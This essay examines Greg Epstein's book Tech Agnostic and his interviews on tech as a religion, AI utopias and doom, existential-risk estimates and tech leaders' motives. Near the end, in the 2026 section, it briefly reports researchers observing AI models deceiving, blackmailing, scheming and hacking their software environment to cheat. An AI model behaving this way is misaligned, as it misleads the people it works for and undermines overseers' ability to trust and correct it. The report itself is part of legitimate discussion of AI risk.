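# Greg Epstein's interviews and talks on Tech Agnostic: AI, tech leaders and a humanist alternative

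## Epstein, the book and the claim that tech is a religion

Greg M. Epstein is an American humanist chaplain at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Humanism is an ethical outlook centred on human welfare and relationships, without belief in a god. A humanist chaplain does roughly for atheists, agnostics and other nonreligious students what a priest or rabbi does for believers. In *Tech Agnostic*, which MIT Press published on 29 October 2024, Epstein argues that "tech" has become the most powerful religion in the world and needs a reformation. By "tech" he means the Silicon Valley industry, its products and its beliefs, not technology in general. He made his case in interviews, articles and talks in the months around publication, and his hosts sometimes pressed him on it.

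Epstein's background is in religion. He grew up in Queens in a family that was culturally Jewish but not religious, majored in religion at the University of Michigan, and spent a summer in Taiwan studying Zen Buddhism. There, as Ross recounts in *What It Means To Be Human*, he concluded that every religion was a human creation. In 2005 the International Institute for Secular Humanistic Judaism ordained him as a rabbi, and he took over Harvard's humanist chaplaincy the same year. His first book, *Good Without God* (2009), became a bestseller. Its subtitle refers to what a billion nonreligious people believe, but Ledewitz (2026), in *What do "heathens" believe?*, points out that Epstein was describing what they could, and maybe should, believe.

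For years Epstein also ran a secular congregation near Harvard, the Humanist Hub, which had eleven staff at its peak. By 2018, when MIT appointed him as well, he had lost confidence in congregations, partly because they took so much work and partly because of Facebook. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg had changed the company's mission to giving people "the power to build community and bring the world closer together". Epstein wrote in *Is Technology Worthy of Our Faith?* (2024), an article for the magazine Nautilus, that this was roughly how he had imagined his own congregations. He began listing ways Silicon Valley resembled a religion. From 2019 to 2020 he was the first "ethicist in residence" at the technology news site TechCrunch, where, according to Harvard Chaplains' *Greg Epstein*, he published nearly forty pieces. The book grew out of that work.

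### The book and the tour

Epstein opens the book in 312 CE with the Roman general Constantine, who had his soldiers paint a Christian symbol on their shields before winning a battle for the empire. Epstein argues that without Constantine, Christianity might have stayed a minor Mediterranean cult. He describes tech's rise the same way, from garage projects to something nobody can realistically opt out of. Constantine chose his god because it was useful in war, and Epstein told Publishers Weekly that tech, too, is "a religion with operational power".

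Tech Agnostic draws on nearly two hundred interviews and covers tech's beliefs, then its practices, then the people who might improve it. Epstein wants a tech reformation that changes tech from within and from its margins, as religious reformers changed their traditions, without abolishing it. Tech agnosticism means judging each of tech's large claims on its evidence, without accepting or rejecting any of them in advance.

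Epstein says the comparison is an old one. He credits Neil Postman, who in *Technopoly* (1992) argued that Americans had moved their faith from religion to technology, and David Noble, who in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) traced the urge to invent back to the urge for spiritual perfection. They wrote about technology, which is about as old as people are, while Epstein writes about tech, a word that took off in the 1980s and has no plural. He told IET, the engineering institution, that there are many technologies but "only one tech".

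Epstein's use of the word "tech" varies, though. In the book, he treats AI and tech as interchangeable for his purposes. At the launch talk, according to Long Now Boston's *Tech Agnosticism for a Better Future* (2024), he meant primarily social media. Elsewhere he says that every industry of any size is now a tech industry, which would include General Motors. A reader therefore has to check whether each claim is about the few people who build AI or about everyone with a phone.

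He wrote the book mainly between 2021 and 2023, a period he was calling "ancient history" by December 2024, so he added newer examples in the Nautilus article. These included Character.AI, a chatbot service with dozens of characters that introduce themselves as gods, and Friend, a pendant that listens to its wearer and, according to its founder, offers the company people once found in God. Epstein had already mentioned the pendant in the book's introduction under its earlier name, Tab. Much of his updating adds examples in this way without changing the argument.

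The public record starts in March 2024, well before publication, when Epstein warned in the Harvard Gazette's *It may be neither higher nor intelligence* that some people were treating AI as a higher power. Shelf Awareness published an interview for the book trade, *Greg M. Epstein* (2024), on 24 July. Anthony (2024) interviewed him for the Observer in *Humanist chaplain Greg Epstein* on 27 October, during release week. On publication day, The Ink published *Tech is a religion. It needs a reformation* (2024), and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein interviewed Epstein at the sold-out launch at Cambridge Public Library.

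Epstein's busiest month was November 2024. Hendrix (2024) published his interview for the podcast of the nonprofit Tech Policy Press, *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse*, on 10 November. Epstein spoke at the Commonwealth Club's *Time for a Tech Reformation?* (2024) in San Francisco on 18 November and appeared on the media critic Douglas Rushkoff's podcast, *The Silicon Valley Religion* (2024), on 20 November. The Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (2024), with Daniel Barcay and Aza Raskin, followed a day later and was the most searching of these conversations. In 2025 he joined a panel at Harvard Divinity School's *Humanity Meets AI Symposium* (2025) on 28 February and gave a talk at MIT on 18 March. The announcement for the MIT talk, the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT's *Book Talk* (2025), introduced a newer question about what to do with messianic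 figures so powerful that the truth of their message seems not to matter.

### How the comparison works

Epstein's working definition of religion is a "combination of institutions, cultures, identities, rituals, values, and beliefs" through which people bind themselves together and find meaning. He deliberately uses the word in its Western, Christian sense because Christianity became the model people used to classify other traditions. He then looks for the elements of this definition in tech.

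The first is a theology, by which Epstein means a religion's grand narrative. In the book, he says tech's narrative is that Silicon Valley will connect all people to one another, make every fact knowable, watch and listen to everyone, and eventually build machines that may surpass us.

Doctrines are the specific beliefs that depend on such a narrative, and most of those on his list come from arguments about AI. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms life. Longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to the welfare of the far future in what we do now. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good, and it has funded much work on AI risk. AI doom is the view that advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. Epstein interprets the singularity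 and the longtermist future as heavens, and AI doom as a hell.

Epstein offers two symbols as tech's equivalents of the Christian cross, both from the book's first chapter. One is the hockey-stick graph, a curve that runs flat and then shoots upwards. The other is the invisible hand, Adam Smith's image for the way markets can turn private interest to public benefit. Raskin, who knows Silicon Valley from the inside, thought the graph was exactly right, and took the belief behind it to be that whatever goes viral is good. The graph is a clever choice, though it differs from the cross in that investors can check it against next year's revenue.

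In Epstein's account, the phone supplies the ritual. He calls it a "stained-glass black mirror altar" to which people genuflect a couple of hundred times a day. In CTech's *When technology becomes religion*, he draws a parallel with his own tradition: the Torah scroll is no idol, yet Jews dress it, put jewellery on it and carry it in procession. In the book he reports opening his own phone 532 times in a week, or 76 times a day, which is well below a couple of hundred but still far more often than most devout people pray.

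The last parallel is hierarchy, with founders, investors and engineers in the place of the clergy and ordinary users at the bottom. CTech repeats the book's figures that 95% of tech entrepreneurs are white and that white men control 96% of venture capital. Epstein's point is that founders attribute their position to merit, much as religious rulers attributed theirs to God's will. The hierarchy by itself shows little, since armies and law firms have steep ones too.

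### Literal, metaphorical, or both

In the book's introduction, Epstein asks whether he is speaking literally when he calls tech a religion or has written an elaborate and annoying metaphor, and answers "Yes." When Hendrix asked him to describe the basics of the religion, he raised the question himself and again answered that it is both.

He then conceded that Silicon Valley as a whole is not literally a religion. He did cite a literal case, Way of the Future, a church for the worship of AI that the self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US government. He asked listeners to "take a ride" with him and try looking at tech as something other than an industry.

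Epstein compares tech to a religion because he wants readers to doubt Silicon Valley the way they already doubt religions. Even devout believers reject most of the world's gods. He told Hendrix that if a strange new church had won a billion followers within a generation, people would know to be critical of it. But because this is technology, which we associate with reason and progress, he said, "we treat it as normal". He told Shelf Awareness that people who live inside a religious empire without knowing it will struggle to decide how to deal with it.

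The metaphor is useful for that whether or not the literal claim is true. A simpler explanation than the literal claim is that much of the religious talk is salesmanship. Thomas Arnold, a researcher in human-robot interaction who shared the Harvard Divinity School panel with Epstein, attributed a lot of it to "the hype business model", since God is the most ultimate term anyone can exploit. Western Sydney University's *Technology will never be a god* raises the same possibility and notes that marketing goods as divine is not new. Epstein had softened his wording by December 2025. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Aparna Balagopalan & Greg M. Epstein Q&A* (2025), he spoke of tech and AI "behaving much like religion at the moment", which is easier to defend than his subtitle, *How Technology Became the World's Most Powerful Religion*.

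### Is he just describing capitalism?

Many of the people Epstein interviewed for the book objected that tech is merely a part of capitalism, and that capitalism is the real religion. His choice of symbols makes this objection easy to raise. He discusses it at length in chapter 1, but in the introduction he answers briefly that technology came first, since aqueducts and spears are technologies and don't amount to capitalism. This reply switches from tech to technology in general. A few pages earlier he says that his subject is tech, which dates from the 1980s, and capitalism is centuries older.

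In the interviews he gave a different answer. When The Ink asked whether tech was only a cult within capitalism, he agreed that "we're just looking at capitalism", but said tech was a sect of capitalism that had taken over all of it. He told Barcay and Raskin that "Tech ate capitalism" and that no capitalism survives apart from the tech kind. The model is Constantine's Rome, where Christianity, which had also been a small sect, took over the empire around it.

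Epstein is right that every large business now runs on Silicon Valley's products, but that doesn't show that tech has taken over capitalism, since every large business also runs on electricity. He would have to show that tech changed what capitalism is after, and the evidence suggests otherwise. Tech companies use the hockey-stick graph to promise investors the rising profits they already wanted, whereas Constantine gave Rome a new god. Barcay, who returned to his old university each year to give talks, noticed that around 2011 or 2012 the computer science students' faith in a science-fiction future gave way to something closer to a business ideology. When CTech raised a related objection, that the real issue is power and the world has always been unequal, Epstein said "That's true" and answered that today's fortunes are unprecedented in size. Their size may well be a reason to worry about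 tech, but it is a weaker reason to call tech a religion.

### Ritual or compulsion?

Barcay said that the mental states of prayer and phone use could hardly be more different, because prayer is contemplative, while his phone whisks him off into "some compulsion or set of clicking". Epstein replied that both are often ways of dissociating. He said that modern stress sets off the body's fight-or-flight response, but people usually can't fight their problems or run from them. They look instead for a way to switch off, which can be prayer or doomscrolling.

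Raskin was not convinced, and called phone use a compulsion. He offered Epstein another parallel, which he thought worked but was somewhat strained. He said people who scroll through TikTok or Facebook let something outside themselves shape how they understand the world, a role religion has long played.

Epstein did not return to the phone example, but turned to beliefs, saying it could be no accident that people in tech talk so much about gods, heavens and hells. This was an odd move, because he writes in the book that he has always thought religious practices more important than beliefs. Raskin's argument is stronger. People who perform a ritual can usually tell you what it stands for, and few could do that for their fortieth glance at a phone. Epstein's own descriptions also support Raskin. He told Shelf Awareness that many people become physically uncomfortable when they are away from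 their devices, and he told CTech that changing our use of technology resembles treating an eating disorder. In Epstein's favour, believers can also carry out rituals compulsively, as Raskin allowed.

### What the definition leaves out

Epstein's working definition of religion is broad enough to include an army or a football club, since both have institutions, rituals, values and beliefs that bind people together and give them meaning. He knows how broad it is. Robert Sharf, his former professor and a scholar of Buddhism at Berkeley, told him that no single test separates religions from everything else. When Epstein asked people for analogies to religion, they suggested elk hunting, the Grateful Dead and South Indian cinema.

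Epstein is willing to count work, sports and CrossFit as religions too, but he ranks them by size. A Boston Globe article quoted by MIT News calls them "at best middling cults". Epstein told Shelf Awareness that tech now has more influence than all the other religions in the world combined.

The word "religion" then adds very little to the argument, which depends on a claim about power that needs its own evidence. Epstein cites billions of devices, trillions of dollars and the economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Furman told him that national output and share prices understate tech's reach, because General Motors and the corner store use it as well. He also said that one historian's description of tech as having taken over nearly every aspect of life "seems true". This is an expert's impression of tech's reach, but Furman was not comparing it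 with Christianity or Islam.

Epstein proposed a narrower test to Barcay and Raskin, that a religion must have a theology. This would exclude elk hunting and CrossFit but include Marxism, which seems sensible. However, it is a problem for the claim that tech is a religion, because that claim combines the founders' beliefs with the users' rituals. Founders who preach the singularity have a theology, but most of the billions of people with phones don't.

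Epstein could answer, as he says in the book, that many observant people treat dogma as an afterthought. He is himself a rabbi who doesn't believe in a god. But belonging holds such people together, and Epstein defines a religion as something that binds people together. When his interviewer at Shelf Awareness suggested that religion unites its members while tech isolates its users, he conceded some of the point, replying that tech "prioritizes and privileges loneliness and isolation". The theologian Anne Foerst, who was writing about technology and religion in the 1990s, told him she didn't object to the label but thought tech was "not a particularly satisfying religion".

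## AI promises and AI doom as heaven and hell

Most of the theology Epstein finds in tech concerns AI. The two clearest examples in the book are a church and a horror story, each centered on an AI god that nobody has built yet.

The church is Levandowski's Way of the Future. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an article he adapted from the book, Epstein recounts that Levandowski closed the church in 2021, gave its last $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund, and announced a revival in November 2023 with what he called a "couple thousand people". On the tour, Epstein told Hendrix that Levandowski expected the new god to be very angry with us if we didn't start worshipping it soon. The Levandowski remarks that Epstein quotes in the article are gentler and describe an AI that might "help us and guide us".

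Epstein uses the term "AI hell" for Roko's Basilisk, a horror story that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that wants to exist as soon as possible so that it can do more good. To make people hurry, it will forever torture anyone who heard about it and didn't help build it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned the topic and said the discussion had done some readers "actual psychological damage". The story does resemble religious teaching about hell, including the need to convert everyone. Epstein also ranks it above Way of the Future as a belief community, in both size and influence, but he gives no figure for how many people believed it.

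Epstein admits that many people who play with such ideas may be joking. As a counterexample he cites Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who told him that he saw the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as "the same thing". Cannon seems sincere, but few people in Silicon Valley share his theology. In public, Epstein talked more about people with money and influence.

### Abundance and the trillions

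Epstein told Hendrix that "Abundance is our birthright", a phrase used by Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, echoes the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply. He added that Altman was asking for perhaps $5 trillion to $7 trillion to build data centres. Altman had also called his own inventions miraculous, Epstein said, while sitting in Harvard's Memorial Church. Epstein told Barcay and Raskin that all this was like the prosperity gospel, which teaches that God wants believers to be rich and that they can become rich by giving their money to the preacher. He said the abundance has so far gone mostly to tech's high priests.

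The comparison captures the tone of the pitch, but investors in an AI company, unlike churchgoers, get shares they can sell. A month later, on the Super Data Science Podcast's *Tech is Our New Religion And It Needs Reformation* (2024), Epstein gave a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI was "absolutely burning cash" and might go under if Altman didn't find the money. That explains the request without any theology. Epstein could reply that Altman uses the theology to persuade investors, and he did tell Barcay and Raskin that people have long used religious awe to get others "to open their wallets".

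Epstein accepts that technology works. He quoted Postman's remark that planes fly and penicillin works, which is more than one can say for prayers, and he agreed with the psychologist Steven Pinker that no earlier period was better to live in. But he warned that this progress may not continue, comparing it to the first minute of a roller coaster ride, when the car is still going up. The warning is fair, although centuries of progress in medicine are better evidence than a minute on a ride. He is more persuasive when he objects to selling technology as *the* solution rather than a solution.

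The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further than Altman. In a passage that Epstein read to the Center for Humane Technology, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved them "is a form of murder". Epstein presented this as an example of anxiety about the far future, but most of those lives belong to people who are ill now or who will die in car crashes before self-driving cars arrive. Raskin had just explained that Silicon Valley calls these people "the invisible graveyard".

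Critics of slow drug approval make a similar argument, and one can examine it by asking how many people would die because of a delay and how many lives the delay might save. The word "murder" makes that harder because it implies that anyone who asks for caution is an accomplice. Epstein's comparison is useful here. Raskin added that a promise of infinite good can justify any amount of harm along the way.

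### Kurzweil and the meaning of life

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, expects people to upload themselves to the cloud and so more or less end death. Epstein says Kurzweil also claims that life will then become meaningful. Shortly before the book came out, Epstein asked him whether this didn't contradict the whole history of religion and philosophy, and whether life hadn't been meaningful already. Kurzweil thought about it and said that maybe it had been "somewhat meaningful".

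Epstein told this story to both Hendrix and the Center for Humane Technology, and it is his best evidence that tech has its own idea of heaven. A man who sees this life as a poor preliminary to the next one does sound religious. However, we have only Epstein's recollection of the exchange, and we can learn about Kurzweil's values from it but not whether his forecasts are any good.

Epstein was less fair about the forecasts themselves. He complained to Hendrix that the singularity is always 10 or 20 years away and "never next month", so nobody can track Kurzweil's progress. But Kurzweil has given a date for an earlier step. Jon Krohn, host of the Super Data Science Podcast, reminded Epstein that Kurzweil predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2029. People will argue about the definition, but they can check that prediction when the date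 comes.

Epstein also told both programmes that Kurzweil had designed or shaped Gemini, Google's main AI system, to bring back his dead father. This is hearsay from Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer known for believing that a company chatbot was sentient, who was describing someone else's motives. Google had dismissed Lemoine in 2022, before it launched Gemini. Barcay confirmed part of the story, saying that Kurzweil had long talked about resurrecting his father through his writings, but that doesn't establish the purpose of a product that hundreds of engineers built.

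Raskin thought Lemoine's case mattered because it showed that a man could bond with a machine so strongly that he gave up his career and reputation for it. Raskin didn't believe the chatbot was sentient.

### Hell, and where the 10% comes from

Epstein told Hendrix that heavens and hells are "really motivational claims". People are afraid to gamble their lives on a threat being false, so they support theologies they would otherwise question. The threat also gives power to anyone who offers a way out. If someone tells him that we are on the precipice and only they can help, Epstein asked, "why shouldn't I follow them wherever they want to lead me?"

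Epstein cited, as an example, a figure from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the effective altruism movement. He said its website gives a 10% chance that "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals don't match ours, will wipe out humanity this century. He connected this figure with *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the organisation's 2022 profile of the problem, was more careful than that, in ways Epstein left out. He put the risk of an "existential catastrophe" from AI within 100 years at around 10%. He defined such a catastrophe as extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, so the 10% includes some futures in which people survive. It also includes deliberate harms, such as AI making conflicts between countries worse. He called the figure a guess based on other people's estimates, and noted that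 some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%.

Ord's own figure for unaligned AI is also about 1 in 10 over a century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, by a researcher who posts as MichaelA, explains that this includes extinction and also a collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover. Ord warns that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the risk from AI could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

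Ord bases his 1 in 10 estimate on what he takes to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a one in two chance of AI systems outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. To get from there to 1 in 10, he must think that such systems, if they arrive, bring about a one in five chance of catastrophe (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). This second number is Ord's own judgement, and there are no earlier superintelligences to check it against. MichaelA suspected that even a factor of three was too confident, and wasn't sure which kinds of AI disaster Ord meant to include. Ord replies to doubters that the exact figure matters less than it seems, since a risk of 1 in 100 would still make this a global priority.

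Epstein is right that this frightening number deserves suspicion. His account of hell explains why such a figure would spread, and why people might drop the caveats when they repeat it, as he did himself. But a motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, not evidence that it's false. To show that 10% is too high, Epstein would have to dispute the one in two or the one in five, and he does neither in these interviews.

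The motive also better fits some groups, such as a charity that raises money to prevent a catastrophe, or a company that says it must build dangerous AI first because others would be less careful. Even these groups were not raising much money through fear at the time. Hilton estimated that people spent around $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while others spent billions on making AI more capable. He counted about 300 people working directly on the problem.

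Some people make sacrifices to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Epstein called a "Nobel laureate doomer", left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Epstein's account of manipulation doesn't explain that very well. The comparison with religion can still hold, because prophets have often given up comfortable lives too, and they may be sincere but wrong.

80,000 Hours has since replaced the page (Qureshi, 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*). The new profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, focuses on AI systems that might seek power for themselves and still puts the problem in the organisation's highest priority category.

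Epstein made a large concession to Barcay and Raskin when he said that, unlike certain religions he could name, this one has "a non-zero chance of actually causing an apocalypse". If so, AI doom differs from hell in the most important respect, because the people who talk about it may be helping to cause it. Ord and Hilton at least tried to estimate how large the chance is, but Epstein never offered a number of his own.

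### Bostrom's digital beings

Epstein gave Publishers Weekly another example of the threat of damnation. He summarised the philosopher Nick Bostrom as arguing that the future could hold trillions of digital beings if we do everything in our power to create them, starting now, and that if we hold back, "we are essentially murdering them".

Epstein didn't name a text, but the closest match is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom starts by estimating that if a civilisation could colonise our supercluster of galaxies and run human minds on computers there, about 10²⁹ potential lives would be lost with every second of delay, far more than Epstein's "trillions". Bostrom then says that this seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but rejects it.

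Bostrom argues that galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to ten million years. Anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should therefore "always opt to maximize safety" if speed and safety conflict. That is the opposite of what Epstein attributes to him. Bostrom also calls the delay an opportunity cost and accuses no one of murder. Andreessen makes the murder charge, and Epstein may have conflated the two arguments.

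The same paper describes an exception for "person-affecting" views, on which we mainly owe something to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On such a view, digital beings who never exist have lost nothing. But if advanced technology might let people alive today live enormously long lives, they have a reason to want it before they die. Anyone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty of old age.

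Bostrom (2026) takes up that exception in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and reaches a conclusion that Epstein would probably find alarming. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprinted, he favours moving quickly to the capability in many cases and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But his argument considers only people who are alive now, not the trillions of digital beings, and he cautions in an online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he has set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk. Epstein's paraphrase combines two separate arguments, taking the digital beings from the one for safety and the hurry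 from the one for speed.

### An apocalypse already here

Epstein's main counterclaim is that our fixation on a "grand narrative" about the distant future makes us neglect what is happening now. He called this the real problem when Barcay asked him whether the worry was that people were getting carried away or that they might be right.

His most vivid example comes from Chris Gilliard, a privacy researcher who spent two days showing him around Detroit. Epstein told Hendrix about a police surveillance scheme there, which he called the Green Light Project, with thousands of cameras across the city. He said it exists to make white suburbanites feel safe when they come in for sport and entertainment, and does nothing to improve the city for its residents. He gave no evidence for that motive. Gilliard told him that "the tech apocalypse is already here", just unevenly distributed, a play on a line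 about the future usually credited to the novelist William Gibson.

Constant police surveillance is serious whether or not an AI ever kills anyone. Calling it an apocalypse makes the point that Black residents of Detroit have more urgent worries than the singularity, but it also changes the subject, because surveillance, unlike extinction, can be reversed. Epstein stretched the word further three days after the 2024 US election, when he said that the result had brought "a little bit more redistribution of the apocalypse".

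His environmental examples are harder to assess. He told the Center for Humane Technology that data centres were using "say 20%" of the water in a small area near Mexico City where farmers are running out of water. He didn't name the area or a source, and "say" suggests he was estimating, so the figure is best treated as an illustration. He told Publishers Weekly that Leah Stokes, a climate policy scholar, had said we already know how to get rid of 75% of our emissions without any "AI magic bullet". That, too, is a private remark reported second-hand, but if it's correct, it is a good argument against waiting for AI to solve climate change. Epstein used it that way when the magazine asked about Jeff Bezos's $100 million pledge for AI climate projects. It doesn't show how much AI adds to emissions or whether AI could help with the other 25%.

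Epstein also did not show that one worry displaces the other. The campaign against AI doom, with 300 people and $50 million, was too small to take up much of the world's concern. The two sides want some of the same things. Epstein said that in most cases he wanted "a willingness to go slower", and told Krohn there might be some benefit in losing the AI arms race with China. Many of the people he compares to preachers of hell would agree, and a slower build-out would also mean fewer data centres drawing water.

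### What if the grand claims are true?

Barcay's central objection, made early in the conversation, was that people who use godlike language about AI aren't necessarily wrong. He feared that they might be right about its power, and that the religious talk would hide the hard work of designing it well and let companies escape responsibility. Later he said it was difficult to call a claim distorted "just because it's grand". Epstein turned to data centres and the present, which are reasonable concerns but don't answer Barcay's objection.

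Epstein's comparison can change the claim it is applied to, as it did in his conversation with Krohn. Krohn suggested that AI systems might gradually become so much more capable than people that we let them govern, and he hoped this would be good for most people, if not everyone. Epstein, who said he was paraphrasing "very loosely", described this as a slow-moving rapture in which the good rise and those who don't deserve it are left out, though Krohn hadn't said anything about who deserved what. Krohn replied that AI would probably help some people and harm others, as technology does today. He asked whether that made him a tech agnostic, and Epstein said that some of it did.

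After the interview with Epstein, Raskin told Barcay that it had felt "a little too dismissive of the raw capabilities" of the technology, and Barcay agreed. Raskin expected AI to change the world more than social media had. He liked Barcay's question about where claims about AI go from grand, which the technology's real scale justifies, to grandiose. Epstein had granted that a chatbot able to pass the Turing test was "pretty cool", but he did not see "sufficient evidence" that AI would transform everything.

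### The dispute in 2026

That position was defensible in November 2024 but is much harder to defend now. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Three years earlier, he said, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic. Amodei sells these systems, but mathematicians and programmers can check such claims, and AI has advanced well beyond them since. This progress does not amount to Kurzweil's heaven, but it supports Raskin's complaint more than Epstein's doubts.

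Amodei also shares some of Epstein's distaste for religious talk about AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, the same month as *Tech Agnostic*, he complained about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and called it dangerous to see practical goals "in essentially religious terms". His second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In it he warned against "doomerism", which for him includes thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". In the same passage he wrote that we were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

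It is possible to reject religious language about AI and still take the danger seriously. Amodei doesn't always avoid such language, since he describes AI as a "rite of passage" with a hugely better world on the other side. Calling people "religious" can also be a convenient way to dismiss them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi accused Amodei of striking down anyone who speaks too plainly about the risk or sounds too weird, and one could say the same of some of Epstein's uses of "doomer".

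In September 2026, warnings came from inside Amodei's company, Anthropic. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, describes how Jacob Coxon resigned after three years training advanced models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him in a personal capacity and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Ord's similar estimate covered a century and included outcomes short of extinction. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed, and that competition kept them building it.

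Epstein's theory about motives fits Hubinger and Marks better than it fits Coxon. Hubinger and Marks still work for Anthropic, which presents itself as the safer AI developer, so a sceptic can fairly ask how the fear might benefit the company. Coxon gave up his job and wasn't offering to rescue anyone.

People still interpret the hopes and fears about AI in religious terms. Gilman, a historian, thinks that both the doomers and the enthusiasts are trying to bring the Last Judgement into the present, with a small group of initiates in charge. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman it was silly to suppose that AI will either make us immortal or kill us all, with nothing in between. Gilman also repeated another writer's crude gibe that Hubinger had made up his number.

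The estimate that we have a nearly 90% chance of surviving to the end of the decade is hard to test, because our survival wouldn't prove it wrong. But people can study how AI systems behave, which they can't do with hell. Amodei reports that researchers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and scheme, as well as cheat by hacking the software they are working in. He doesn't think such behaviour makes catastrophe inevitable, or even probable, but he thinks it makes the risk real.

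## What Epstein says about tech leaders and their power

Epstein also tries to explain why tech leaders talk this way and want what they want. His first explanation is psychological and starts in the book. His second is political, and he developed it in public after Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election with the help of Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX.

### The drama of the gifted technologist

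Epstein adapts his psychological account of tech leaders from *The Drama of the Gifted Child*, by the psychotherapist Alice Miller. In Epstein's summary, Miller argued that clever children can learn, even from loving parents, that they are lovable only if they are outstanding. Such children grow up believing that their worth depends on what they achieve, and being ordinary makes them feel worthless. Epstein calls the version he sees in Silicon Valley and at elite universities the "drama of the gifted technologist".

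In the book's introduction, Epstein writes mostly about his own sense of worth. Leaving an MIT conference in 2019, he tapped his transit card on a reader that displayed "Not Enough Value", and for a split second he took it as a comment on himself. His father had judged himself by what he earned and achieved, and passed the habit on to him. Epstein names no tech leaders in that passage and often writes "we".

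In an essay for TIME after the election, Epstein called Musk and the investor Peter Thiel "avatars" of the drama and said that it now drives the AI arms race. His examples included Altman's search for trillions and Thiel's belief that success in venture capital takes a "near-messianic attitude". He agreed with Yudkowsky, a leading doomer, about the motives of the people building AI, and quoted his remark that "ambitious people would rather destroy the world than never amount to anything".

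Miller also described grandiosity and depression as two sides of the same thing. Barcay raised this on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, suggesting that tech's grand story about itself might be the other side of "feeling not quite enough", and Epstein agreed. That same week, on Rushkoff's podcast, Epstein spoke of the "tragic irony" of tech's extraordinarily successful prophets. He said to look at them for a little while and ask yourself, "do they seem fulfilled?"

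Epstein didn't say how one would tell. He has spent two decades listening to students, though he doesn't claim to have counselled Musk or Thiel. That experience gives his view some weight, but people who seek out a chaplain are not a random sample, and nobody else can check what they told him in confidence.

The account also fits too many people to explain what separates Musk from others who feel they are not enough. Epstein calls the drama a kind of "official psychopathology of the Ivy League", which would include many lawyers and surgeons. It also fits Epstein himself, who became a chaplain.

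It is also hard to see what evidence would count against this claim. In Strike Graph's *Open Source vs Commercial* (2025), a podcast recorded that June, Epstein discussed William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading effective altruist who took a low salary and so looks like an exception among people who want to win at everything. Epstein answered that the main currency in that world is being told you're smart, and that MacAskill had earned plenty of it. But if Epstein would infer the same craving from a fortune or a modest salary, neither is evidence for it.

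He added that MacAskill and his friends had bought a "$20 million castle". Six months earlier, on the Super Data Science Podcast, he had said that it cost $17 million and that he believed it was in Scotland. The building is a manor house near Oxford, which an effective altruist charity bought as a conference centre.

Even if Epstein's diagnosis of tech leaders is correct, we can't use it to judge their technology, because an unhappy engineer can still build a good rocket. Whether the leaders are fulfilled matters more to students deciding whom to copy, and the TIME essay is partly about those students. Epstein says it is common for students on campuses like his to idolise Musk and Thiel. At a lunch in 2023 with about twenty students from Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, he suggested that they had worth simply for existing, and one said she found the idea laughable. He compares the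 belief that success in tech will save you to the Puritanism of Harvard's founders, who divided people into the elect and the damned.

By June 2025 Epstein had a simpler version. He told Strike Graph that some people learned as children that they could win things, that winning gave them a substitute for feeling loved, and that they built companies so they could keep winning. He added that most people in tech just get good at something and take a job, and that he meant the ones who tend to become leaders. This is more plausible, since an industry that rewards growth above everything may well promote people who can't bear to lose. But showing it would require comparing tech founders with other executives or with their own employees.

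### Cyborgs, and the man who trusted Musk

Epstein was blunter about Musk when he spoke to Hendrix, saying that Musk "doesn't really understand healthy human relationships". He theorized that Musk's attempts to relate to people had often gone wrong while technology had worked for him, so Musk now applies technology to everything. In Epstein's view, Musk looks to Mars when he could be improving this world, and to AI when he could be learning to understand his own emotions.

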